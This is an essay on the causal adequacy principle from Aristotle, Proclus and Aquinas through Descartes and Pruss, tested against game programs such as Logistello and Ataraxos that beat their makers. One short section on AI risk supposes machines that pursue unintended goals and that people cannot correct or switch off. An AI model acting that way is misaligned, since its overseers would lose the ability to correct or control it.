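# Can an effect exceed its cause? The causal adequacy principle and the doubt that machines can outstrip their designers

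## What it would mean for a machine to exceed its designer

In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Buro wrote Logistello, a program that plays the board game Othello. *Frequently asked questions about the match*, a web page from shortly before the program met the world champion, describes Buro as "a lousy Othello player". Logistello played the champion, Takeshi Murakami, in August 1997 and won all six games. By then no human could match the best Othello programs.

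The causal adequacy principle, which seems to rule this out, is the claim that a cause must contain at least as much reality or perfection as its effect. "Perfection" here means any positive quality a thing can have, such as heat, life, sight or knowledge. Philosophers have held versions of the principle since antiquity. In the best-known wording, from 1641, René Descartes requires "as much reality in the efficient and total cause as in its effect" (quoted in Lee, *Descartes' Causal Principles*). The efficient cause is whatever produces the effect.

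The causal adequacy principle rests on the idea that nothing comes from nothing. If a pot of water became hotter than the flame under it, we would look for a second source of heat, since the flame can't pass on heat it doesn't have. Defenders of the principle deny that an effect can exceed its cause, but they don't insist that the cause have exactly the same quality as the effect. Many accept that it may instead have a higher quality, or the power to produce the effect.

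If Buro takes the place of the flame, the effect is Logistello, a program he wrote that played Othello better than he did. That skill must have come from somewhere, and Buro is the obvious candidate, but he can't have given the program a skill he lacked. So either Logistello didn't exceed Buro in the sense that matters, or something besides Buro supplied the rest, or the principle is false. Each view has had supporters, who disagree partly over words, because "exceed" and "cause" both have more than one meaning.

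Buro's is not the only such case. In *I Can't Lose*, Schaeffer describes himself as a novice at checkers, "a duffer". In August 1992 he sat in a London hotel opposite Marion Tinsley, the world champion, and relayed the moves of his program Chinook, the first program to earn a place in a human world championship match. Tinsley won that match. The computer scientist Noam Brown "was never very good at poker", according to MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown*, but he went on to create the first program to beat the world's top players at no-limit Texas Hold'em.

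### Four senses of "exceed"

Gabriele Farina, who helped build a program that plays the board game Stratego, says in MIT News' *Games people — and machines — play* that it has always awed him that human-made mathematics could yield systems that, "in some sense, outperform their creators". The strength of this claim depends largely on which sense he means.

In the plainest sense, a machine exceeds its designer if it is better at one task. For a game, one can settle this by playing enough rounds under fair conditions. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky, Farina and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game match between the researchers' Stratego program, Ataraxos, and Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. The researchers spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. They paid him extra for every win and draw,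 and told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

A result like that only concerns Stratego. Logistello couldn't play checkers or drive a car. Few people find it strange that a machine should beat its maker at one physical task. Schaeffer asks who would want to race a car or compete with a forklift at weightlifting. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, made the same comparison after his defeat, telling a reporter that he had been like the sprinter Carl Lewis competing with a motorcycle. (The newspaper printed "a car competing with a motorcycle".) Othello skill feels different to many people because it is mental, but in this first sense it is another task with a score.

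Being better at most tasks is a much larger and vaguer claim. It depends on which tasks count and how much weight each gets, and tying shoelaces and proving theorems don't obviously deserve equal weight. A general method is also different from a general machine. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build programs for a shorter form of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. They call all of these programs Ataraxos, but the one that learned Stratego doesn't play Hanabi. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by one procedure, was general in the same limited way. A machine that exceeded people at most tasks would need to have its abilities together in one system, so that it could use one to support another.

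In either of these senses, a machine can exceed its designer while exceeding hardly anyone else. A weak player can write a program that beats its author every time but loses to everyone at the local club. Beating the best human specialist is a stronger result, and outdoing all of humanity working together would be stronger again.

A machine may also exceed its designer by being more complex, meaning roughly that it has more parts, or that a full description of it would be longer than anything the designer wrote or could keep in mind. Logistello is an example. On his page about the program, *LOGISTELLO*, Buro offers the source code, which he worked on from 1992 to 1998, and warns that it won't play Othello as it stands. The download leaves out the opening book, the tables of numbers that the program used to judge positions, and the 17 million training positions behind those tables, though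 it includes the software for making the tables. The working program therefore held a great deal of detail that Buro never typed. But a program can be complex without being good at its task. Randomly shuffling the numbers in those tables would make Logistello play terribly without making it any simpler.

Older philosophers cared most about the last sense. A difference of degree is having more of the same quality, as one fire is hotter than another. A difference of kind is having another sort of quality, as people often hold thought to differ from motion. On this view, a stone can't come to think by moving faster or having more parts. Someone who holds it can accept the six–nil score and still say that Logistello never ranked above Buro, because Buro understood what a game was and the program only did arithmetic. Whether enough difference in degree can add up to a difference in kind is disputed.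 The two comparisons are separate in any case, because winning at Othello doesn't show that a machine thinks, and the score would stand even if the machine didn't think.

### The designer alone, or everything that went in

The ambiguity of "cause" matters just as much. On the designer reading, the cause is the designer alone, whether one person or a team, so a machine cannot have an ability its designer lacks. On the total-cause reading, the cause is everything that went into the machine, including the designer, the rules, the data, the feedback and the computation. This reading allows Logistello to be better than Buro, as long as it isn't better than everything that produced it taken together.

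For Logistello that collection is fairly well documented. Buro attributes the program's strength to powerful hardware, an efficient version of standard search techniques that other people had invented, and several new methods of his own for judging positions, narrowing the search and learning from earlier games. The collection also includes the rules of Othello, the millions of positions from which the program learned, and the games it played against itself. Murakami writes that it had been playing itself around the clock since 1993 and had come up with countless effective openings that human players had overlooked or dismissed as unpromising. Buro didn't supply those openings, and according to *Frequently asked questions about the match* he played so badly that he didn't dare to interfere with the program's choice among them.

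The same page draws a contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Chess experts helped the IBM team tune the program's evaluation of positions and prepare its openings. So machines vary a lot in how much of their skill comes from people who already have it. On the total-cause reading, the chess experts are part of the cause of Deep Blue, whether or not anyone would call them its designers.

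We can test the designer reading directly by having the designer play the machine, though a defender may reply that this compares the wrong things. Buro had a talent for devising such programs, which Logistello lacked, and perhaps that is a higher ability that somehow includes the lower ability to play. Murakami's reaction leaned this way. He writes that after the match he felt admiration for Dr. Buro, who had put so many ingenious ideas into the program.

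The total-cause reading is harder to test because we must first say what it means for a cause to "contain" something. Nobody had thought of Logistello's new openings before the program found them. They did follow from the rules of Othello, in the sense that the rules determine which lines of play are good, much as the axioms of geometry determine which theorems are true. Anyone who accepts that a one-page rulebook therefore contains every good opening can keep the total-cause reading fairly easily, but it then rules out far less than it seemed to. Otherwise, they have to find the openings in some other part of the cause or give up the reading.

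### How machines come by their abilities

A *program* is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. The programmer writes the instructions but need not foresee their results. Buro, for example, didn't write down a reply to every Othello position. In many programs, the instructions also use stored numbers that can be adjusted. Logistello had tables with a number for each arrangement of discs along an edge, in a corner, on a diagonal and so on. Buro chose which patterns to include, and linear regression, a standard statistical method for fitting numbers to data, then calculated the value of each arrangement from the training positions.

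*Learning from feedback* is a way of setting such numbers by trial. The program does something and receives a score, and a fixed procedure then shifts the numbers so that whatever scored well becomes more likely next time. Computer scientists call the main family of these methods reinforcement learning. The score comes from an *evaluation signal*, which is whatever tells a system which of its results is better. It can be very thin. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game on a reward that registered only whether it had won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The result of a finished game contains no advice about how to play. (An evaluation signal is not the same thing as an "evaluation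 function", a phrase common in writing about game programs. The latter is a program's own estimate, in the middle of a game, of who is ahead.)

*Self-play* is training in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Ataraxos learned this way, making the decisions that had led to wins more probable. The method needs no human opponents or records of human games, and the opposition gets stronger as the program does. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that programs in the style of AlphaGo, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, learned faster through self-play than by starting with the games of human grandmasters.

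*Search* means generating many candidate moves, programs or proofs and testing them. Logistello searched about 160,000 positions a second on an ordinary 1997 PC. Murakami estimated that during the match he followed several lines ten to fifteen moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and that this is about the limit for a human. Logistello checked every line to a depth of 14 and the promising ones to 22. In games with hidden pieces, Ataraxos first generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, then plays out its possible moves under each arrangement and compares the results. Search and learning usually work together, since what the program has learned can guide the search, and the search can correct what it has learned.

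*Imitation training* is training a model to reproduce what people wrote or did. The large language models behind today's chatbots start out this way, by predicting the next word of human-written text. The evaluation signal here is closeness to the human record, so it's less clear how such a model could surpass the people it copies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising results from AI systems, discusses the current dispute over whether trained models can produce new knowledge or can only interpolate, that is, fill the gaps between their examples. It argues that they can produce new knowledge, but only if they learn from a reward. One of its examples is Libratus, the poker program that Brown built with Tuomas Sandholm. In 2017 it outplayed champions using very large "overbets", which were not part of top-level human play at the time.

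### Why the question matters for AI risk

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous have roughly the same structure. Machines may become more capable than the people who make them at planning, scientific research, persuasion or breaking into computers. These machines may pursue goals that people didn't intend, and people may then be unable to correct them or switch them off. The causal adequacy principle would block the first step. If the designer reading is true of abilities like these, the argument fails whatever goals the machines might have.

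The argument doesn't depend on every sense of "exceed", though. Whether people can keep control of a machine depends on what it can do, so the machine wouldn't have to be higher in kind than its makers, conscious, or more complex than a brain. It might not have to be better at most tasks either, if it were much better at a few important ones, which don't include Othello. Some worries about AI don't depend on machines exceeding their designers at all, because a machine that is worse than its designers at everything can still help a criminal or make a fatal mistake in a hospital.

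## The principle in ancient and medieval philosophy

The causal adequacy principle builds on an older claim about change, which Aristotle made in the fourth century BC. Cold water can become hot, and someone who can't play the harp can learn to. Aristotle called these capacities potencies and contrasted them with actuality, the state of really being hot or really playing. In his view, only something already actual can fulfil a potency, so water that is only potentially hot stays cold until something acts on it. The *Metaphysics* gives two examples of the rule: "man from man, musician by musician".

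Aristotle held that the actual comes before the potential in the species, though not in the individual. A seed exists before the man who grows from it, but an earlier man produced the seed, and the series runs back to an eternal first mover. He thought about crafts in the same way. A house comes from a house, in the sense that the builder has its form in mind before starting work.

Both examples in the rule concern kind, not degree. Aristotle says that a musician needs a musician as a teacher, but he doesn't say the teacher must be the better player, and some pupils had presumably always surpassed their teachers. He also knew that people learn the harp by playing it. The sophists had turned this into a puzzle by asking how a learner can do what he can't yet do. Aristotle answered that the learner must already have some part of the skill, which leaves room for practice to supply much of the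 rest.

Edward Feser, a modern follower of Thomas Aquinas, derives a version of the causal adequacy principle from Aristotle's rule. In *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), he argues that only actual heat, not potential heat, can melt an ice cube. He concludes that whatever is in an effect must "in some way" preexist in its total cause, because otherwise some potential would have become actual without anything actual to cause the change. Scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities and their successors, call their version of the causal adequacy principle the principle of proportionate causality.

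The conclusion is stronger than the premise. If I rub two cold sticks together, they get hot. The movement is actual, but nothing hot was there beforehand. The example fits the principle only if "in some way" covers motion as well as heat, and most of the later argument about the principle is about how broadly to read that phrase.

### Proclus's proof

Aristotle's rule doesn't rank causes above their effects, but Proclus (410–485), who led the Platonic school at Athens, tried to prove that causes are superior. His *Elements of Theology* sets out 211 propositions with proofs, in the manner of Euclid's geometry. Proposition 7 is that everything that produces another thing is better than what it produces (translated by Thomas Johnson as *Metaphysical Elements*, 1909). This goes further than the causal adequacy principle, which allows cause and effect to be equal.

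Proclus begins his proof with three possibilities: the producer is worse than its product, equal to it or better. He then rules out the first two. By considering only these three, he assumes that any two things can be ranked on a single scale. Buro was better than his program Logistello at inventing programs and worse at Othello, and it isn't clear how to combine those comparisons into one ranking.

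Proclus supposes that a product is equal to its producer and asks whether the product can produce anything in turn. If it can't, it lacks a power that its producer has, so it is inferior. That follows if the two are alike in everything else, but a product that can't produce anything might make up for it in some other respect.

Proclus considers the case in which a product can itself produce, and each thing in the series produces its equal. He says all beings would then be equal and none would be better than any other, which he takes to be absurd. But a series of equals would make only its own members equal. Horses could go on breeding equally good horses forever without becoming equal to stones.

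The remaining option is that the product makes something unequal to itself. Proclus replies that equal powers produce equal things. The producer made its equal and the product didn't, so their powers must have differed. He assumes that the worth of a product depends only on the worth of its maker. But two equally good potters will make different pots if one of them has bad clay. So Proclus hasn't shown that a product can't equal its producer. If he had, it would follow that every parent is better than their child, in every generation.

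Proclus argues that a producer cannot be worse than its product. The producer gives the product its being and all of its power, and if it could make something better than itself, it could also make itself better. It would want to, because all things naturally desire the good. So it would have perfected itself first, and would not be worse than its product.

This is the step that bears on machines, and it assumes that a giver supplies all of the recipient's power and can give itself whatever it can give another. Neither assumption holds for Buro. He didn't supply all of Logistello's power, since he invented neither Othello nor the computer. And he could load tables of numbers into a computer but not into his own head, just as an optician can grind a lens that shows more than any eye can see. Proclus was thinking mainly of causes that give from their "very being" (Proposition 18), and the second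 assumption may be more natural for those. He adds there that such a giver has primarily what its effects have only secondarily.

Proclus immediately used Proposition 7 to argue that causes cannot run in a circle, because the same thing would then be both more and less powerful than itself. He also rejected an endless series of causes, and concluded in Proposition 11 that everything comes from one first cause. Medieval readers met these ideas through the *Liber de Causis* ("Book of Causes"), an Arabic abstract of Proclus that circulated under Aristotle's name, although Aquinas knew its real source.

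### Aquinas on the man and the sun

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used the principle to argue that the perfections of all things are in God (*Summa Theologiae*, part I, question 4, article 2). He held that any perfection in an effect must be in the cause that produces it. A univocal cause is of the same kind as its effect and has the perfection in the same form, as when a man begets a man. An equivocal cause is of a different kind and has the perfection "in a more eminent degree". His example is the sun, which medieval science credited with generating living things.

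Aquinas supports this by comparing causes with materials. A statue exists potentially in a block of marble, but this is an imperfect way of existing. An effect also exists beforehand, or "virtually", in the power of the cause that will produce it. Aquinas holds that this is a more perfect way of existing, because matter as such is imperfect and an agent as such is perfect. He concludes that the perfections of all things must exist in God in a higher way, since God is the first cause of everything.

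Thomists now usually distinguish three ways for a cause to have what it gives. *Formal* containment is having the same property: the flame under a pot is itself hot. *Eminent* containment is having a higher property. A teacher who understands why long division works has something better than the bare routine that a pupil picks up. *Virtual* containment is having the power to produce the property. A fist doesn't have a black eye, but it can give one. (Descartes used the first two terms in his own principle, which Feser (2011) calls a variation on the scholastic one.)

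Aquinas offers virtual containment as a reason for thinking that the cause has the perfection in a higher way, so he didn't neatly separate virtual from eminent containment. Joseph Rickaby, annotating Aquinas in *Of God and His Creatures*, glosses the Latin *eminenter* as "virtually and in a better way". The difference matters because virtual containment alone is a much easier condition to meet.

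### Flies without parents

Spontaneous generation should have been a problem for any principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause. Aristotle and Aquinas both believed that flies come from rotting flesh, without a parent fly. Carl (2020), in *Thomas Aquinas on the Proportionate Causes of Living Species*, reconstructs how Aquinas reconciled such cases with the principle.

The explanation depends on heat, which in Aristotle's physics reaches the earth from the sun. In ordinary reproduction, the father's semen heats the mother's matter in a structured way, like a saw that could keep up the carpenter's movements after leaving his hand. Aquinas often cited Aristotle's remark that "man and the sun generate a man", and took it to mean that the sun is the principal cause and the father its instrument. In rotting flesh, the heat works without a parent, on matter that happens to be in the right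 condition. The fly is an accident with respect to the decay, but it already exists virtually in the power of the heavenly body.

Aquinas considers the objection that a heavenly body isn't alive and so can't be a source of life. He replies that it acts by the power of a living being that moves it, either an angel or God, and adds that the philosophers hold that heavenly bodies are themselves alive. He seems content with either answer. Carl compares the angel to a baker, who intends the bread and uses the fire but doesn't give fire its power to bake. If falling stones happened to grind some wheat, rain wetted the flour and a brushfire baked the dough, the result would be a loaf made by chance.

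Aquinas did insist that what he called perfect animals, such as horses, which have more complex organs, need parents. (The Persian philosopher Avicenna had allowed that even human beings could arise from suitable matter.) Carl shows that Aquinas based this requirement on the rule that a distant cause needs intermediaries to produce a strong effect, not on the idea that only a horse contains what it takes to make a horse. A furnace can warm a distant object, but to set it alight someone has to carry the flame over on a candle.

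Aquinas also exempted instruments from the rule that no effect exceeds its cause. A saw contains no idea of a bench, but a carpenter can use it to make one. Tools also let the carpenter do things he could not do with his bare hands. This account differs greatly from the designer reading, because it does not rule out a maker using tools to produce what the maker could not produce alone.

Aquinas's biology is wrong, since flies hatch from eggs. I think his method is a more serious worry, because whenever an effect seemed to exceed its causes, he could always add more causes to account for it.

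### Does "virtually" exclude anything?

The main objection to the principle is that virtual containment makes it trivial. Pruss (2025), in *A Thomistic argument for the Principle of Proportional Causality*, credits the point to a student, Colin Causey. To have a perfection virtually is just to have the power to produce it. Any cause of a perfection had the power to produce it and therefore had it virtually, so the principle excludes nothing. By this standard, Buro virtually had the ability to play world-beating Othello as soon as he was able to write Logistello.

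Carl, who is sympathetic to Aquinas, concedes nearly as much. He says that on this reading the principle requires only that a cause be able to cause what it causes, and that it "doesn't tell us very much on its own". The principle is more informative if virtual possession is also a superior kind of possession, as Aquinas thought. But Aquinas's reason, that agents as such are perfect, is hard to take seriously in the case of the fist.

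Feser believes that both sides of the dispute about the mind presuppose the principle. Materialists argue that the mind can't have an immaterial side because it arose through purely material processes. Many dualists argue that it does have one, so something besides matter must have contributed. Perhaps both do presuppose the principle, but they must also be assuming that matter lacks the power to produce anything immaterial. If matter had that power, it would contain the immaterial virtually, and the principle would be satisfied. The principle doesn't establish what matter can produce, so both sides need a separate argument for that assumption.

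### Pruss on degree and kind

Pruss's version leaves out virtual containment, so only something that has a perfection formally or eminently can cause it. This makes the principle exclude things, including some that seem to happen. Two parents who are bad at mathematics can have a child who is a mathematical genius. Ugly monkeys typing at random can produce a beautiful poem, and a robot assembling parts at random can make a stronger and smarter robot.

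Other cases keep Pruss from dropping the principle, though he says it is tempting to do so at this point. He asks how something conscious can come from things that aren't conscious, and how things that represent can come from stuff that represents nothing. He asks the same about dignity, about activity, and about getting an "ought" from an "is". He grants that many philosophers today see no impossibility even here, but he expects most of them to find these cases puzzling in a way that the genius child is not.

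Pruss proposes that the counterexamples involve differences of degree, while the puzzling cases involve differences of kind. The parents have some mathematical ability, only much less of it. The new robot is a more sophisticated collection of moving parts. The monkeys count because "being productive of beauty is a kind of beauty", which sounds much like the virtual containment he has just rejected. Pruss also observes that the most plausible way to show that consciousness could come from unconscious matter is to show that it is fundamentally the same sort of thing.

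If he is right, a machine that is smarter than its designer is no more mysterious than the genius child, as long as being smarter is a matter of degree. Human designers can think, so the restricted principle gives no reason why they couldn't pass thought on to a machine, even if, as some may object, real thought differs in kind from anything a machine does.

Pruss isn't satisfied with "differences in kind" as it stands, because dogs and wolves are different kinds and pretty much everyone agrees that dogs can come from wolves. So he tries to build the principle on understanding instead. He writes G ≤ H, for two types of good G and H, when it is possible to understand G by understanding H. If each makes the other understandable, they count as cases of the same perfection. If understanding H gives an understanding of G but not the reverse, then H's perfection ranks strictly higher. He then needs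 four premises:

- A perfection that ranks higher in this order is a better kind of perfection (the Axiological Thesis).
- By understanding a cause, one understands its effect (the Causal Thesis).
- To understand a thing, one only needs to understand the goods it has (the Understandability Lemma).
- If several goods can occur together, their combination is also a good (the Conjunction Lemma).

Suppose x causes y to have a good G, which is a case of perfection P. By the Causal Thesis, understanding x is enough for understanding G. Let H be the combination of all x's goods, which is itself a good by the Conjunction Lemma. By the Understandability Lemma, understanding H is enough for understanding x, and so for understanding G. Therefore G ≤ H. Call H's perfection Q. Q is either the same perfection as P or ranks higher. If it is the same, x has P formally. If it ranks higher, Q is better than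 P by the Axiological Thesis, and x has P eminently.

The argument is valid as far as I can see, but Pruss himself says that the first three premises depend on large and controversial parts of Aquinas's system. The Causal Thesis looks the weakest, because knowing everything about two mediocre mathematicians doesn't obviously give anyone an understanding of their daughter's genius. One could stipulate that understanding a cause includes understanding whatever it has the power to produce, but that would reintroduce virtual containment under another name. Q is also an odd sort of higher perfection, since it is everything good about the cause combined. The parents could therefore contain their daughter's genius "eminently" without having any single quality better than it.

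Pruss ends by suggesting that the principle be limited to irreducible perfections, those that one can't understand by understanding any combination of lower ones. He finds it plausible that such perfections exist, but says he hasn't yet thought through the pros and cons of this limit.

### Evolution as a test case

Thomists disagree about whether the principle rules out biological evolution. Michael Chaberek, who supports intelligent design, argues that it does, because no being can convey more actuality than it has, and so new genera of living things can't come from old ones. He accepts only diversification within "natural species" that God made. Dennis Polis has argued that evolution and classical metaphysics are compatible, and reports that Chaberek disputes nearly every point.

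Feser thinks evolution is clearly no counterexample, because biologists explain a new trait by factors such as genetic mutations, changes in the environment and selection pressures, all of which belong to the total cause. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution gets something from nothing. But the mutations and the environment have sight or wings only in the sense that together they could produce them. So the reply seems to rest on virtual containment, and Causey's objection applies to it.

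Tabaczek (2019), in *What Do God and Creatures Really Do in an Evolutionary Change?*, gives a fuller Thomist account. In this account, a new species has many causes, including mutation, the reshuffling of genes in reproduction, genetic drift and natural selection. The parents of its first member help to bring it into existence, but they are also instruments that, like a carpenter's saw, contribute to something beyond their own capacity. The principal cause of the new creature's nature and existence is God. This meets the demand for a cause adequate to its effect, but only for people who already accept that such a cause exists.

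Tabaczek also lists passages from Aquinas that support different views of how species originate. In one, Aquinas writes that God directly created the first members of species such as man and the lion. In another, he allows that new species may still appear if they already existed in the powers of things made earlier. His examples include the mule, which he regarded as a species between the horse and the donkey.

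Carl himself concludes that nothing in Aquinas's metaphysics rules out even a horse arising by chance, if some other physical agent could act on suitable matter as a stallion's semen does. Whether any agent could do this is a question for biologists. He is uneasy about Thomists who hold that God puts each new form directly into matter that chance has prepared. Aristotle and Aquinas developed their account of generation against Plato, who had placed the causes of species outside the material world, and they meant to show that the animals and the sun were enough to explain it.

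## Descartes's version and the objections of 1641

Descartes used the causal adequacy principle to prove that God exists, whereas Aquinas had used it to describe God. Descartes published his *Meditations* in 1641 together with six sets of objections from other scholars and his replies. Several of these critics attacked the principle directly, and he explained it more fully in his replies than in the main text.

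### The argument of the Third Meditation

At the start of the Third Meditation, Descartes is trying to doubt everything he can. He is sure that he exists, that he thinks and that he has ideas. He isn't sure that anything outside his mind matches them, and even arithmetic isn't quite certain, because a god could have made him go wrong about it. To remove this doubt, he wants to prove that there is a God who doesn't deceive him. He doesn't yet know that nature exists, so he can't argue from its order and can only ask what caused his ideas.

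All ideas are equally real as events in a mind, but some represent things with more reality than others. In the *Meditations*, Descartes calls the reality that an idea represents the idea's "objective reality". The term comes from medieval philosophy and means nearly the opposite of what a modern reader would expect, because "objective" here refers to the object as it exists in thought. The reality that a thing actually has is its "formal reality".

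Descartes distinguishes three main levels of reality. The lowest consists of modes, or ways a thing can be, such as the shape of a piece of wax. Finite substances, such as a stone or a human mind, are above modes and can exist by themselves. God, an infinite substance, is at the top. Mattey (2011), in *Lectures on Meditation Three*, explains the order by dependence. A shape can't exist without something that has it, but the wax can lose that shape and still exist.

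Descartes then says that a total and efficient cause must have "at least as much reality" as its effect. He claims to know this by the "natural light", his name for the mind's ability to see that some things are plainly true. He asks where the effect could get its reality, if not from the cause, and how the cause could give it that reality without having it. He applies the principle first to things, arguing that only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can heat a cold object.

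Descartes then extends the principle to what ideas represent. The cause of an idea must actually have at least as much reality as the idea represents. One idea may come from another, but he holds that the series must end in an original that actually has the reality the ideas only represent. An idea can therefore fall short of its original, as a poor portrait does, but can't surpass it.

Descartes next goes through his ideas, looking for one that he couldn't have produced himself. He could have assembled the ideas of angels and animals from those of himself, bodies and God. The ideas of heat and colour represent so little reality that they could come from him too. He isn't extended in space, as far as he knows, but extension is only a mode and he is a substance, so he may contain it eminently, that is, in a higher form. That leaves the idea of God, which represents an infinite substance. Since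 he is finite, he can't be its cause. He concludes that something infinite must have caused it, and so God exists.

According to Sinkler (1989), in *Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite*, critics usually reject the argument because they doubt two of its premises, not because they think it invalid. These premises are that the causal principle applies to ideas and that only a being like God could be responsible for the idea of God. Mattey also thinks it far from obvious that the principle applies to ideas, and offers a possible counterexample from the late scholastic Francisco Suárez. Suárez held that the senses receive only the accidental features of things, and that the intellect forms its idea of a substance from these. If he was right, something with less reality causes an idea of something with more. Descartes could avoid this counterexample only by denying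 that we know substances through the senses, which he did.

### Does "nothing comes from nothing" support the principle?

When his critics asked for a clearer proof, Descartes replied that the principle "comes to the same thing as the common saying" that nothing comes from nothing. He argued that if an effect had something its cause lacked, that thing would have come from nothing.

This treats two claims as one. Something might come from nothing because it has no cause, or because its cause didn't already have it. The saying rules out only the first. When a chemistry teacher mixes colorless solutions of lead nitrate and potassium iodide, a bright yellow solid appears. The yellow has a cause, which a chemist can describe in detail, although neither liquid was yellow. To get from the saying to the principle, we must add that a cause can only pass on what it has. Descartes's second question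 assumes this, and it is persuasive largely because of the word "give". A person must have a coin to give it away, but giving doesn't always require having, since a film can give people a fright without being frightened.

A defender may reply that the yellow isn't a real addition. Descartes thought ideas of colour so confused that he couldn't tell whether they represented anything, whereas he clearly perceived size, shape, position and motion in bodies. But the particles in the yellow solid have an arrangement that they had in neither liquid. If a new arrangement counts as extra reality, the teacher produced extra reality from causes that lacked it. If it doesn't count, people can make any arrangement they like, including a computer program, without violating the principle.

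Descartes also made the saying that nothing comes from nothing hard to use as evidence for the causal adequacy principle, because he used the principle to explain the saying. He wrote that "nothing" can't be a cause because it wouldn't contain what is in the effect. Mattey thinks the principle depends on the saying instead, and cites David Hume's complaint that this kind of explanation begs the question. The explanation treats "nothing" as a cause that fails to contain the effect, but a thing without a cause has no such cause.

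### Hobbes on more and less reality

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked whether reality comes in degrees, so that one thing can be more of a thing than another. If Descartes thought so, Hobbes said, he should explain it as clearly as a proof requires. Descartes's reply is short. In Jonathan Bennett's modern version, *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* (2017), he repeats his ranking, adds a level between modes and complete substances in case anything belongs there, and calls it all self-evident.

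Dependence gives the ranking some sense, but it doesn't make reality an amount. A tree's shadow depends on the tree, not the other way round, yet it's unclear what it would mean for the tree to contain more reality. The principle requires amounts because it rules out an effect with more reality than its cause.

Even if we accept the scale, it is too coarse to rule out Logistello. Buro and the computer that ran his program are both finite substances, and playing Othello well is at most a mode, so Buro had enough reality to cause either. He eminently contained championship Othello by the same reasoning that let Descartes eminently contain extension. That reasoning would also apply to a machine that outdid people at everything, as long as it was finite.

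In his reply to the Second Objections, Descartes gives a more demanding version of the principle, in which whatever is in the effect was previously in the cause, "either in similar or in more eminent form". This version applies to each feature of the effect, not just its level, so it might rule out a skill that no part of the cause had. How much it rules out depends on what counts as a "more eminent form", and the best evidence for that is an example about a machine.

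### Caterus and the intricate machine

In the First Objections, the Dutch theologian Caterus denied that the content of an idea needs a cause, because he thought the content was only a label and that causes don't produce labels. On his view, for the sun to be "in" someone's intellect is just for that person to think of it, and this does no more to the sun than looking at it does. In case Descartes still wanted a reason why an idea has one content and not another, Caterus answered that the human intellect is imperfect and can't take in everything at once, and so conceives it piece by piece.

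Schmitter, in *The Third Meditation on objective being*, traces this disagreement to scholastic debates. In a tradition that began with Duns Scotus, a thing as known has a "diminished" kind of being that still needs a cause. Suárez held that merely possible things need no cause, but that how people come to think of them needs an explanation, which the intellect is enough to provide. Descartes wanted causes for differences in content and didn't think the intellect was always enough.

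Descartes agrees with Caterus that thinking about the sun does nothing to the sun. But the idea is something in the mind, and we can ask why it has the content it has. Suppose someone has the idea of a very intricate machine. Saying that the idea exists only in the mind, or that the mind produced it as it produces all its thoughts, doesn't explain why the idea has this much intricacy and not less. Descartes allows three possible sources. The person may have seen a real machine of this kind, may know a great deal about mechanics, or may have an intelligence subtle enough to invent the machine without previous knowledge. In each case, he says, the source must contain all the intricacy of the idea, formally or eminently.

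If the person saw a machine, this is easy to understand, because the intricacy was in the machine and the idea copied it. It is harder to understand if the idea came from knowledge of mechanics, because someone who understands levers, springs and gears doesn't already have a plan of every machine they could build from them, only the means of working one out. And an intelligence with no knowledge of mechanics needn't have anything in it that resembles a machine. It contains the intricacy only in the sense that it can come up with it, which is hard to distinguish from virtual containment. So Descartes's principle doesn't limit inventors to what they have already seen or learned. Mattey calls the analogy puzzling for a similar reason, since human creativity seems to allow designs more intricate than anything the designer has experienced.

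The example does answer Caterus's appeal to imperfection. Descartes replies that ignorance of mechanics can't explain why someone imagines a very intricate machine instead of a cruder one. Similarly, anyone surprised by Logistello, Buro's Othello program, is right to ask what gave it its skill, and Buro's being bad at Othello doesn't explain that.

Descartes then argues that the idea of a machine displaying "every conceivable kind of workmanship" must come from a cause that really has every kind. He needs this step because the idea of God contains every perfection. But a child may have such an idea simply by thinking of the best machine there could be, without working out every wheel as an engineer might, so the child's idea doesn't need a great engineer as its cause. Hobbes thought that people are in a similar position with God. He says we reason our way to a first cause and give it a name,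 just as a man born blind who warms himself at a fire knows that something is heating him and learns to call it "fire", though he has no idea of its shape or colour.

The example is also about a design that someone already has in mind. Nobody had thought of the numbers in Logistello's tables before a calculation produced them, so there was no earlier idea whose source we could look for.

### Flies, plants and endless counting

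The Second Objections, which came mainly from the French friar Marin Mersenne, include the counterexample that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants even though they are lifeless. One of Descartes's several answers is that this objection can't occur to anyone who follows the *Meditations* in order, because they have set aside all their beliefs about material things. That may protect the order of his proof, but it doesn't defend the principle, which is supposed to be true of flies as well.

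Descartes also argues that if flies have some perfection that sun, rain and earth lack, these aren't an adequate cause of flies. He says it would be irrational to doubt an evident principle merely because we hadn't found the rest of the cause. He happened to be right about flies, since his critics had left out the eggs. But he could have given the same reply to any counterexample, just as Aquinas could always add another cause.

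His remaining answer is that animals lack reason, and so have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. He regarded an animal as a complicated machine, and on this view nothing gains any perfection when mud turns into a fly. This is difficult to reconcile with his reply to Caterus, because a fly is far more intricate than mud. If a cause must contain the intricacy of its effect, then the sun, rain and earth must contain the fly's. If it needn't, then an intricate idea doesn't need a cause that contains its intricacy either. Descartes could say that God designed the fly, but that repeats the missing-cause reply.

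Mersenne's circle also suggested that a person could form the idea of God by finding some degree of perfection in themselves and imagining ever higher degrees without limit. Descartes accepts much of this. He tells Hobbes that anyone can form the idea of God's understanding by indefinitely extending the idea of their own, but he denies that we could have this ability if God didn't exist. He compares it to counting. We can't count to a largest number, but we can grasp that there is always a number beyond any we think of, and he claims that we must have received this power from a more perfect being. The comparison seems to work against him, because a person or a mechanical counter following the very short rule "add one" can reach numbers that nobody has ever thought of.

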